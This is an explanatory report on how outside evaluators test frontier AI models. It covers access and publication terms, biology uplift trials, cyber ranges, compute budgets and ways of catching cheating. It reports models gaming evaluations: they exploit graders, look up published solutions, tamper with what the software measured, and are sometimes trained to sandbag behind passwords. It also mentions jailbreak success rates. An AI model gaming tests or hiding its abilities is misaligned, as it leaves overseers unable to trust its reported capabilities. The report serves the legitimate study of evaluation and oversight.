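Transluce wrote that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Outside researchers made the same complaint about the whole program in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that the assessors have narrow assignments and that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees. Even Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone the company hasn't approved in advance. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack.

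She wants interviews because employees "tell you what you're missing". An evaluator with a list of approved documents may not know which others to ask for. Access to Slack messages would help in a similar way, because people write more frankly to colleagues than to an auditor, but it would also expose much that is unrelated to safety, including personal matters and product plans. Letting the evaluator search only for agreed topics might be a reasonable compromise, though it would miss concerns that employees worded differently.

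OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. This is a fair defense of a pilot, but a weaker defense of the gap between the pilot and the "employee-like access" Altman promised in September.

Gyges objected to Anthropic's plan on different grounds in September, before the company published its terms, arguing that METR would have no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where supervisors place resident examiners inside the largest banks. But a bank can't send its examiner away after an unwelcome report, because the law gives the examiner the right to be there. The October terms removed Anthropic's veto over publication, which is a real concession. METR is still there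 by invitation, though, and an evaluator that expects to need another invitation has a reason to be tactful.

### The fight over publication

Anthropic's Amodei wanted evaluators to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) reported that both companies were privately asking for considerable control, citing two anonymous people familiar with the talks. The article appeared on October 13, two days before Anthropic announced its terms for METR, so the final terms may be more liberal than those the companies first sought. It isn't clear which demands each company made or later dropped.

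The companies' worries are reasonable. An embedded evaluator may learn how a model was trained, which is what a competitor would most like to know, and METR has already tested the internal models of four rivals. Reuters' sources described a fear that evaluators' staff would take such knowledge to another company, and people in this small field do move between developers and evaluators. Both companies may also be preparing to sell shares to the public at very high valuations, and a leaked training method could cost them far more than an embarrassing report would.

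One remedy under discussion was to have company employees watch the embedded teams at work. That would make theft harder, but few employees would criticize their employer with a colleague listening. Another was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at a second at the same time. If the ban covers individuals, the burden seems modest, because an organization can send different people to each company. If it covered whole organizations, it would waste scarce skill and make it harder to compare rival developers. OpenAI also lists disclosures of conflicts and cooling-off periods among its protocols. In other industries, a cooling-off period makes people wait before they take a job where their knowledge would be valuable. Such a wait addresses the fear of knowledge reaching rivals more directly than surveillance does, and it doesn't interfere with the evaluation.

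Safety is a second good reason for developers to want some control. A working method for getting past a model's safeguards is dangerous until the company has fixed the weakness. OpenAI's principles for assessors therefore include time to fix findings before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* allows such a delay for security vulnerabilities, which it defines as reproducible flaws that attackers could soon exploit and that have a feasible technical fix. It puts most problems with a model's behavior in a separate category. The distinction is useful because a report that a model deceives its users gives attackers little help, and the users would be better off knowing. A contract that allows the same delay for every finding gives the company more control than security requires.

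Trade secrets are harder to separate from evidence about risk. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the two can overlap, which can lead to arguments and redactions. For example, if an evaluator concluded that a model's training rewarded it for hiding its intentions, the evidence would be a description of the training, which is what the company wants to protect.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the public needs this evidence and not only the evaluator's verdict. Financial auditors can apply settled rules to a company's accounts, but nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control. A good score on a safety benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to game the benchmark. Other researchers therefore need to be able to check the reasoning, and on this view, removing the evidence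 damages an AI evaluation more than it would damage a financial audit. This seems right for now, although the argument should weaken if evaluation methods mature.

Evaluators can still criticize a developer honestly under terms that allow some redaction. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was published in November under terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

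A right of this kind helps readers judge redactions. In its report on the risks from agents inside four companies, METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Without such a statement, readers can't tell whether a redaction is harmless or removes the main evidence.

### What to settle before signing

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside testers, has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. The table below lists six terms that an evaluator should settle before signing and a reader should look for in the finished report. The last column applies them to METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

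| Term | What to settle | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The start date, the number of days before release, and what happens if the release date moves | METR's post gives no dates |
| Model version | The exact checkpoint, whether its safeguards are on, and notice of later changes | Final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, and access to the raw chain of thought |
| Scope | Who chooses the questions, and whether the evaluator can follow up on a surprise | METR used its own software tasks and focused on capability |
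| Publication | Who decides whether the report appears, and the deadline for the company's review | OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post |
| Redaction | The permitted categories, and whether the evaluator can disclose and dispute each cut | An informal understanding limited the review to confidential material |
| Exit | Who can end access, for what reasons, and whether the evaluator can still publish | METR's post gives no exit terms |

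The approval clause matters most here because it gave OpenAI the right to block conclusions based on non-public information, which could have negated the other terms. METR was free to publish the parts of its work that relied only on information that has since become public. That probably includes much of what it found about cheating, since others can now test the released model on similar tasks.

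OpenAI had more control over the conclusions that readers most wanted. METR's judgment that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals rested partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and METR's remarks about the model's unwanted behavior drew on internal incidents that OpenAI had described. METR found OpenAI's ability to catch such incidents reassuring. If the same private material had led METR to less favorable conclusions, OpenAI could have kept them out of the report.

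There is no particular reason to doubt METR's statement that the review changed none of its conclusions. But the public sees only the reports that a company has approved, so even many reports with similar assurances would not show how often a company had refused approval.

A better clause would give the developer a fixed number of days to identify passages that fall into a short list of confidential categories. The evaluator would remove those passages, describe in general terms what was missing, and explain whether a conclusion depended on it. After the deadline, the evaluator would publish the report whether or not the company approved. Such a clause is realistic, because Anthropic's October terms for METR already include the narrow categories and the right to discuss redactions, and they contain no veto.

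METR defended the looser arrangement as a way to try out the mechanics of outside evaluation without the friction of a formal oversight relationship. That made sense while both sides were still learning what a test needed, but it makes less sense once a developer wants to cite the result as evidence that its model is safe. By then, the informal understanding about what the company may cut should be written into the contract, so that it still applies if OpenAI's lawyers change or the findings are bad.

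## Choosing the question and the kind of test

An evaluator whose contract lets it choose its own questions must still, before testing, turn a worry such as "AI might help terrorists make a virus" into a claim that some result could disprove or weaken, because almost any result would fit the worry as worded. Worried people will feel confirmed if the model recites textbook virology, and skeptics will feel confirmed if it makes mistakes.

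### From a worry to a claim

A testable claim specifies the harm, who would cause it, the steps they would have to take, which step the model might make easier, and what result would count as a dangerous amount of help. If the harm is an outbreak started by someone with no laboratory training, that person would have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, do the bench work and release the virus. Beginners usually learn bench work from a teacher in person, so a model that could replace the teacher might make this step much easier. An experiment could then test the claim that beginners with the model complete the bench work at least twice as often as beginners with only the internet, and could refute it.

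The kind of test depends on which actor the evaluator is concerned about. A trained biologist can already do the bench work and may lack only some specialist knowledge, and written questions can measure fairly well whether a model has that knowledge. For an inexperienced actor, AISI suggests using prompts from recorded conversations between such people and AI systems, since an expert would phrase the questions better than a novice would.

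Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that some developers' safety frameworks separate deliberate misuse from harm that nobody intended. Evaluators need a capability test for misuse and a propensity test for accidents. The Forum also points out that finding weaknesses in software helps the people who repair them as well as those who exploit them. A high score on a cyber test therefore doesn't show whether attackers or defenders gain more.

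The step that matters most is the bottleneck, where most people who attempt the harm would fail. A model that makes another step easier hardly changes the risk. Outsiders can review whether a developer's questions address the bottleneck that experts identified. But AISI warns that working out in detail the steps that lead to a harm often requires highly sensitive information, so readers may have to trust that the right bottleneck was chosen.

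AISI wants to settle in advance which results would put a model over a capability threshold. Otherwise a developer or an evaluator can respond to an unwelcome score by raising the threshold. Developers also act before a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that it set out plans to strengthen safeguards, expand testing and bring in outside experts when its models approached its "High" threshold for biology in June 2025.

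There is no agreed limit on how much a model should be able to help a beginner. A limit such as "beginners succeed twice as often with the model" is easy to test but arbitrary, and a ratio alone can mislead. Doubling a 5% success rate enables far more additional people to succeed than doubling a 0.1% rate, so the limit should also include an absolute figure.

### Kinds of test, from cheap to realistic

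Question sets require the fewest resources of any kind of test. Software grades multiple-choice answers. For open questions, AISI uses a second language model that follows a marking guide written by specialists, and it calibrates that model against human graders. The tests take a few days to run and can cover many subjects. They measure knowledge and written problem-solving. A low score is some evidence that a model can't supply the knowledge, provided the evaluator tried hard to draw it out, while a high score is mainly a reason to investigate further.

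AISI uses these tests as the first of three tiers. Surprising results lead to one to two weeks of further work, including some probing by experts, and a large jump in ability can lead to several weeks of intensive testing. The danger is that the first tier misses a problem, because nobody will then run the test that would have caught it. AISI considers it an open question how far the first-tier tests can stand in for the more intensive ones.

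In expert probing, a specialist spends hours or days with the model. AISI's experts either work through the steps of a fixed scenario or give the model a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far it gets. A specialist can follow up on an odd answer and notice mistakes that no marking guide anticipated. But AISI usually tries each scenario only once, so the results show what can happen but give little evidence of how often. Experts also use their own knowledge to steer the conversation, so the results are a poor guide to what a beginner would get from the model.

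Agent tasks test whether a model can act on what it knows. Some are short puzzles, while others, called cyber ranges, are simulated networks that the agent must attack from beginning to end. A model can do well on the puzzles and poorly on the ranges. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert-level puzzles on average, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, but it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company in only two of ten attempts. Building a range accounts for most of the expense, and a run can cost less than a few hundred dollars. Success proves that the model and its scaffold can do this task in this environment, but failure is weaker evidence because a better scaffold or a larger budget might have changed the result.

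Attempts to defeat safeguards measure the protection around a model's abilities, and they need skilled attackers, sometimes for weeks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its set of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is an improvement on a fixed list of attacks, but about one request in twelve still got through, and a real attacker isn't limited to the list. In February 2026 AISI published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests, against the best-defended systems. When a team fails to defeat the safeguards, the result shows only that this team didn't find a way through in the time it had.

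Most worries about misuse concern how much difference a model makes to the person using it, and controlled trials with people come closest to measuring this. These trials are uplift studies that randomly assign who gets the model, so a clear difference between large groups is good evidence that the model caused it. Trials are slow and expensive, and AISI considers it impractical to run them for every subject of concern. But they can make cheaper tests more useful by showing how capable a model has to be before people benefit from it.

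### Whether the score measures the danger

A test has construct validity if its score reflects what the evaluator cares about. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a bioweapons test with questions about pathogens, which may measure knowledge of general microbiology instead. Similarly, a test in which an agent searches for a hidden flag might measure skill at puzzles more than skill at attacking real systems. Evaluators could check validity by seeing whether high scorers also succeed at the real task. They can't do that for a biological attack, so they use harmless substitutes and ask specialists how closely these resemble the real task.

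Even a valid test stops being informative once models get nearly everything right, because a perfect score doesn't show how far a model's ability exceeds what the test requires. This problem is called saturation. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, has 41 tasks in which a model tries to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. In July 2026 the strongest models achieved the most serious outcome on about 20 of them. GPT-6 Astra later scored 100%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, but only 39.0% on a version rebuilt from flaws found in the previous three months.

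Evaluators can include challenges that current models can't solve, so that the test can still measure improvement in later models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a set of 226 cyber challenges, of which GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither model solved any at the hardest level. However, challenges that no model can solve don't show which models are closer to solving them.

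Leaked questions also inflate scores, because a model may have seen the answers in training, or an agent with internet access may look them up. When CAISI examined transcripts from Cybench, a public set of 40 cyber challenges, it found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a challenge by finding a solution online, and one in which OpenAI's o3 did. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models on 23 cyber tasks and found that the average pass rate fell from 41.5% to 26.1% when passes that involved cheating were excluded. Searching for published solutions was one of several ways the models cheated.

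Evaluators can write new questions, which is expensive, or keep questions private, which makes them harder for outsiders to check. Comparing scores on old and new questions helps to detect a leak but doesn't prove one. Astra's drop from 100% on older flaws to 39.0% on newer ones might mean that solutions to the older flaws had spread online, or that the newer flaws were harder to exploit.

A third failure is to leave out the part of the job that stops most people. This is hard to spot because every question in the test may be accurate, unpublished and difficult. In biology the missing part is often manual skill, and one large experiment has measured how much that matters.

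### A trial with 153 beginners in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 153 beginners had eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. They had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological sciences. They worked alone and attended up to 39 four-hour sessions.

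An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The first group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before learning their group. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

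The participants used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome measure was success at all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions, and had them choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items.

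| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only | Ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62; P = 0.759 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | P = 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 | P = 0.025 |
| A typical task, estimated from pooled results | n/a | n/a | 1.42 | 95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

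AI made no statistically significant difference to the main outcome. But the confidence interval, the range of true ratios reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a cut of about three quarters to an increase of more than two and a half times. The trial therefore can't rule out that beginners with AI succeed at least twice as often, but it is evidence against a very large effect, such as a fivefold increase.

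The trial was inconclusive because so few participants succeeded. Hong and colleagues chose the number of participants by assuming that 18.8% would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it. They estimate that, at the success rate they actually saw without AI, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results lean toward a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and grew cells successfully about six days sooner. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These results are weaker evidence than a positive main result would have been, because the researchers chose the pooled analysis after the trial and didn't adjust the separate tests for the chance that one of several would look significant by luck. The better result among people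 who attended regularly also excludes those who dropped out, possibly for different reasons in each group.

The developers' own Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board that authorized publication. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design. They also registered their main outcome before the work began and published their code, which makes it harder to hide an inconvenient result. After the trial ended, they lowered the threshold for producing the virus because participants had received too little material to reach the original one, but they did so before learning who was in which group.

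The null result is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. Participants had trouble assembling DNA partly because the models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and newer models could avoid such errors. The participants were also inexperienced with AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. People have since had time to get better at using the models.

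Some obstacles may remain even as models improve. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video shows how to handle cells better than text does. The trial also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, so even its few successes don't show that a beginner could carry out the whole process. The trial supports neither a developer's claim that its newest model is safe nor a critic's assumption that the newest model must have removed these obstacles. Only another trial would settle the matter, and this one took about six months from its last session to publication.

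### The same generation of models, tested on a computer

Written and computer-based tests from the same period produced far more alarming results. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory work, the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even within their own specialties. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) then tested whether beginners could benefit from this ability. They gave 57 people problems from eight sets, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest.

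Beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores. That comparison is a little unfair to the experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the study was designed to give beginners ample time. A few participants also found questions from two of the sets online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on one of those sets early.

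Better models can't explain the difference from the laboratory trial, because participants in both studies used models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. But the tasks were different. A beginner can copy a model's correct answer onto a form, but at a bench has to turn it into the right movements, notice when the cells look unhealthy and work out what went wrong. Even on written tasks, people were losing some of the benefit, since models working alone in Zhang and colleagues' study often outscored the beginners who used them.

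Government evidence from the period is closer to the more alarming findings. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covered biology as well as cyberattacks. According to the news site DIGIT, it found that AI helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not previously have done. Hong and colleagues cite the report among earlier laboratory studies that had ten or fewer participants, lasted a short time, or both. Small studies can detect a large effect on an easy task and still be a poor guide to a long sequence of hard ones.

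The results of the two methods can both be right, because by mid-2025 the models could probably supply much of the knowledge a beginner lacked, while the practical work remained hard. The laboratory trial is the better guide to the risk from untrained people. Question sets deserve more weight when the concern is someone who already has practical skill and a laboratory, because missing knowledge may be what holds them back.

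### A simulated network with no planted way in

Cyber evaluators can get closer to the real task, because a model can attack a copy of a network without harming anyone. In July 2026, CAISI (2026) and AISI jointly published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, whose developer, Moonshot AI, was about to release its weights. One test used "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

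On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model at cyber tasks, averaged step 11. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The two institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. They didn't extend the conclusion to well-defended networks, because the range had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a planted route to the goal.

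The planted route seriously weakens the test's construct validity. An agent that knows every puzzle has a solution can keep looking for it, while a real attacker may face a network with no usable way in. AISI spent five months building a harder range, called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published in December, reports the first results. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary user could do.

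Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports 12 completed runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. Unfinished runs can hide failures, so readers should check whether the evaluator explains any it leaves out. Even so, this many successes for each model are hard to attribute to luck.

The environment still differed from a real company's. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the caveats in AISI's technical report. The range had automated protection but no security team to respond to an intrusion, and AISI had turned off one standard Windows defense for technical reasons. AISI had also intended the models to break into the outer machines first, but a setup mistake let them reach protected systems without doing so. These differences all made the attack easier. The attack may have been harder in another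 respect, because the network had none of the neglected old equipment that gives attackers an opening in many real organizations.

AISI said the results support OpenAI's judgment that both models reach its "Critical" threshold for cyber ability. The results also show that these models can break into a network even when nobody has planted a route in. They can't show how often the models would succeed against defenders who notice the attack and fight back, and AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

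If success is the only measure, Zero Energy was also saturated as soon as AISI used it on these two models. But GPT-6.2 Astra was faster and cheaper, with a median run that took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Recording time and cost lets an evaluator keep comparing models on a range they all solve while it builds the next one.

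## Running the test: drawing out ability, catching cheating and containing the model

A model can fail a test it has the ability to pass because it refuses, lacks a tool or has too small a computing budget. A score is therefore a lower bound on ability, and someone who tries harder may get a higher score from the same model. Cheating causes the opposite error, since a pass that exploits a flaw in the test is no evidence of the ability being tested. Evaluators have to guard against both errors and keep the model from doing damage outside the test.

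### What moves a score

The computing budget can greatly change a result. Evaluators usually stop the agent once it has used a set number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising this limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved scores on software engineering tasks by about 25%. On AISI's own narrow cyber tasks, raising it from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the strongest models' 80% time horizon, the length of task they complete 80% of the time, from about 2 hours to 14 hours.

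A low token cap understates ability most on long tasks. AISI found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person one minute, millions on an hour's work and billions on a week's work. No model it tested could finish The Last Ones, the simulated 20-hour network attack, with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator with a cap of 10 million would have reported that no model could complete the attack. Real attackers could exceed that limit just by paying for more tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens brought gains of up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the operator.

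Newer models also gain more from extra tokens, so a low cap can hide progress. AISI's estimate of the past year's trend in cyber ability was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. On a set of medical questions, though, every model stopped improving within the usual budget, probably because a model can't check a medical answer the way it can check code by running it.

The number of attempts also affects the result. AISI reported that a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. If the model's true success rate on Cooling Tower was 30%, a single attempt would have had a 70% chance of failing.

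The effect of prompts and scaffolds is harder to isolate. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares models on a contest to train a small language model efficiently. Kimi K3's best run closed 52% of the gap to the human record in one scaffold and 46% in another, though luck could explain some of the difference. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a more careful comparison of five models on the same tasks in METR's old test software and in AISI's. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% time horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78. These differences were well within the margins of error, and they almost vanished on a larger set of tasks for the three models METR checked. The choice between two competent general scaffolds seems to matter less than a tenfold change in budget.

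Refusals can also push a capability score down to zero. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes using a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training to test how well the model could run a simulated covert influence campaign.

Further training can uncover abilities that prompting misses. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports experiments on "password-locked" models, which researchers had trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Both further training and direct changes to the models' internal activity recovered the ability. The result shows that prompts alone can miss an ability, as they could with a model that deliberately underperformed. Because the models were artificial and fairly small, it gives no estimate of how much a frontier model's score understates its ability.

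### A sound procedure

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a procedure that other evaluators could copy. METR first tries the model on a small development set of tasks to pick a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to ability. It then freezes those choices and tests the model on a separate, larger set, with six independent runs per task. If METR tuned its prompts on the test tasks, the prompts would fit those particular tasks and the score would be too high.

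Evaluators should also choose the budget before they see any results, or they could pick the one that gives the score they want. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting a curve of scores over a range of budgets. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, readers can see that the test ended before the model reached its limit. AISI now tests at several budgets and looks for the point at which more tokens no longer help the model complete harder tasks.

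The evaluator must also decide what feedback to give the agent during the run. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers per run. In one condition the software told the model whether each answer was correct, and in the other it only confirmed that the answer was saved. Immediate feedback on correctness is realistic for a break-in, because an attacker can tell whether it worked, but much less realistic for biology, where a mistake may not show for weeks. Such feedback can also reward guessing, so a report should give the number of submissions as well as the score.

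After the runs, someone has to read the failures and separate those caused by broken tasks, refusals or exhausted budgets from those that show the model's real limits. The passes need the same scrutiny, because an evaluator that investigates only failures will keep correcting the score upward. METR's whole process typically takes one to two weeks, partly because its software breaks or tasks need repair. The report should list what the evaluator didn't try, such as further training or a scaffold built for the task, because readers otherwise can't judge how far the model's true ability might exceed its score.

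### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete its tasks as quickly as they can. For each task, it takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that one very slow person can't distort much. It then runs the AI agent on the same tasks and records how often the agent succeeds.

Next, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. One way to write it is:

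p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human needs, and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the value of t at which the formula gives a 50% chance of success. If h is two hours and b is 1, the agent has a 67% chance at a one-hour task and a 33% chance at a four-hour task, and its 80% horizon is 30 minutes.

The horizon measures task difficulty, and agents usually finish tasks much faster than people do. It also doesn't show how unevenly an agent performs on tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, so an experienced employee might do the same work faster. Nearly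 all the tasks involve software, so the horizon is a poor guide to other kinds of work.

The method is weakest on long tasks, the range the strongest models have now reached. METR's January 2026 suite has 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31, and the rest are estimates. When METR introduced this suite and new test software, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes. METR attributes such changes mainly to the different tasks and to random variation between runs. Two months later, METR (2026) explained that correcting a mistake in the curve fitting had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

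### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated so often that its estimated time horizon depended mainly on how METR scored the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Assumes the model couldn't have solved those tasks honestly |
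| Drop from the data | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Leaves no data on several informative long tasks |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Treats exploiting the test as if it were the ability |

The second interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. Estimating the task length at which the model's success rate falls to 50% requires long tasks that the model sometimes fails. Once METR dropped the cheating attempts, several of those tasks had no data left, and very different curves fitted the remaining results about equally well.

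The first figure is the most conservative, and it might serve as a lower bound if METR caught all the cheating. But even its interval covers an eightfold range, and METR endorsed none of the three figures. METR relied instead on the long-term trend and OpenAI's own benchmark scores, which can support a rough comparison with rival models but not a precise estimate of the model's ability. The trend also can't show whether a new model has departed from it.

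### Claude Opus 5.5 and the shortage of hard tasks

METR (2026) published its evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. METR had ten business days of API access and used five tasks, far too few to fit a time-horizon curve. It asked whether using the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It didn't try to verify compliance with Anthropic's capability thresholds, and it gave no verdict on whether the model behaves as intended.

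Anthropic's system card states that the model is far from replacing the company's researchers and that external testing was consistent with this. The testing did fit that claim, but it did not confirm it. Anthropic also had the chance to edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text.

METR had the same difficulty with other models. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper bound on what the model could do. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that every public model METR had tested had failed. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. In its November summary on Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step forward on tasks with checkable answers. It based this judgment primarily on one task,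 a restricted version of the contest to train a small language model, and on information from Anthropic.

The reliance on developers' information therefore continued after the trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR needs harder tasks, but each one takes a long time to build and even longer for a person to complete. Later in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's new measurements of public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. An agent can't pass such a task by exploiting an automatic grader, but human grading is slow, and graders may disagree about what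 is useful.

### Catching cheating

METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task's instructions rule out. METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks also affects how often models cheat, so a cheating rate describes a model in a particular test.

Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI define cheating more strictly in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*. They call any pass that doesn't reflect the intended ability "unearned", but count it as a violation only if the record shows a specific way around the task, a deliberate choice to use it, and a connection to the grade. If a lax grader accepts unfinished work, the pass is unearned, but the model hasn't cheated. Evaluators can use this distinction to decide whether they only need to repair the grader or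 should also worry about the model's behavior.

Luo and colleagues examined 3,810 passing runs. On SWE-Bench Pro, a public set of programming tasks, they found violations on 73% of the tasks they compared for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate was 11% for the newer Fable 5.1 and zero for GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5 still had violations on 67% of the tasks that Fable 5.1 also passed, so the improvement isn't just a result of the newer models passing fewer tasks. But the test settings weren't identical, and a low rate is reassuring only if the detection method would have caught subtler cheating. The rate also depends on the tasks. Luo and colleagues cite an earlier METR result in which o3 cheated in 30.4% of runs on one set of tasks and 0.7% on another, possibly because it could see how the scoring worked in the first set.

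Reading the transcript, the record of everything the agent wrote and did, is often the only way to find out how it reached a correct answer. METR flags suspicious runs with language models, with keyword searches and by hand, and several people then review them. This work is slow but necessary, because a run can mix real progress with cheating. The forum post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier quickly, in which Fable found a record solution and also tampered with what the software measured. The recorded improvement of 22% included the effects of both.

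Transcripts alone can mislead, however. *BenchShield* (2026) gave a language model the task description, the transcript and the outcome, and asked it whether the agent had cheated. It was right only 36% of the time. The model lacked the grader's source code and the records of what had affected the score. Luo and colleagues gave their automated judges more evidence, including the grader's output and the submitted answer. The judges agreed with two human reviewers on all 31 cases where the humans agreed with each other, but the humans disagreed on another eight, which were presumably the hardest.

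Other checks don't depend on interpreting the agent's reasoning. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) recalculates the results out of the agent's sight and looks for inconsistencies in logs and files. When a check finds a flaw, blocking the known exploit may not be enough. Luo and colleagues blocked the original exploit in one task, but the protected answer was still reachable by another route. They recommend running new agents on the repaired task and confirming that an honest solution still passes.

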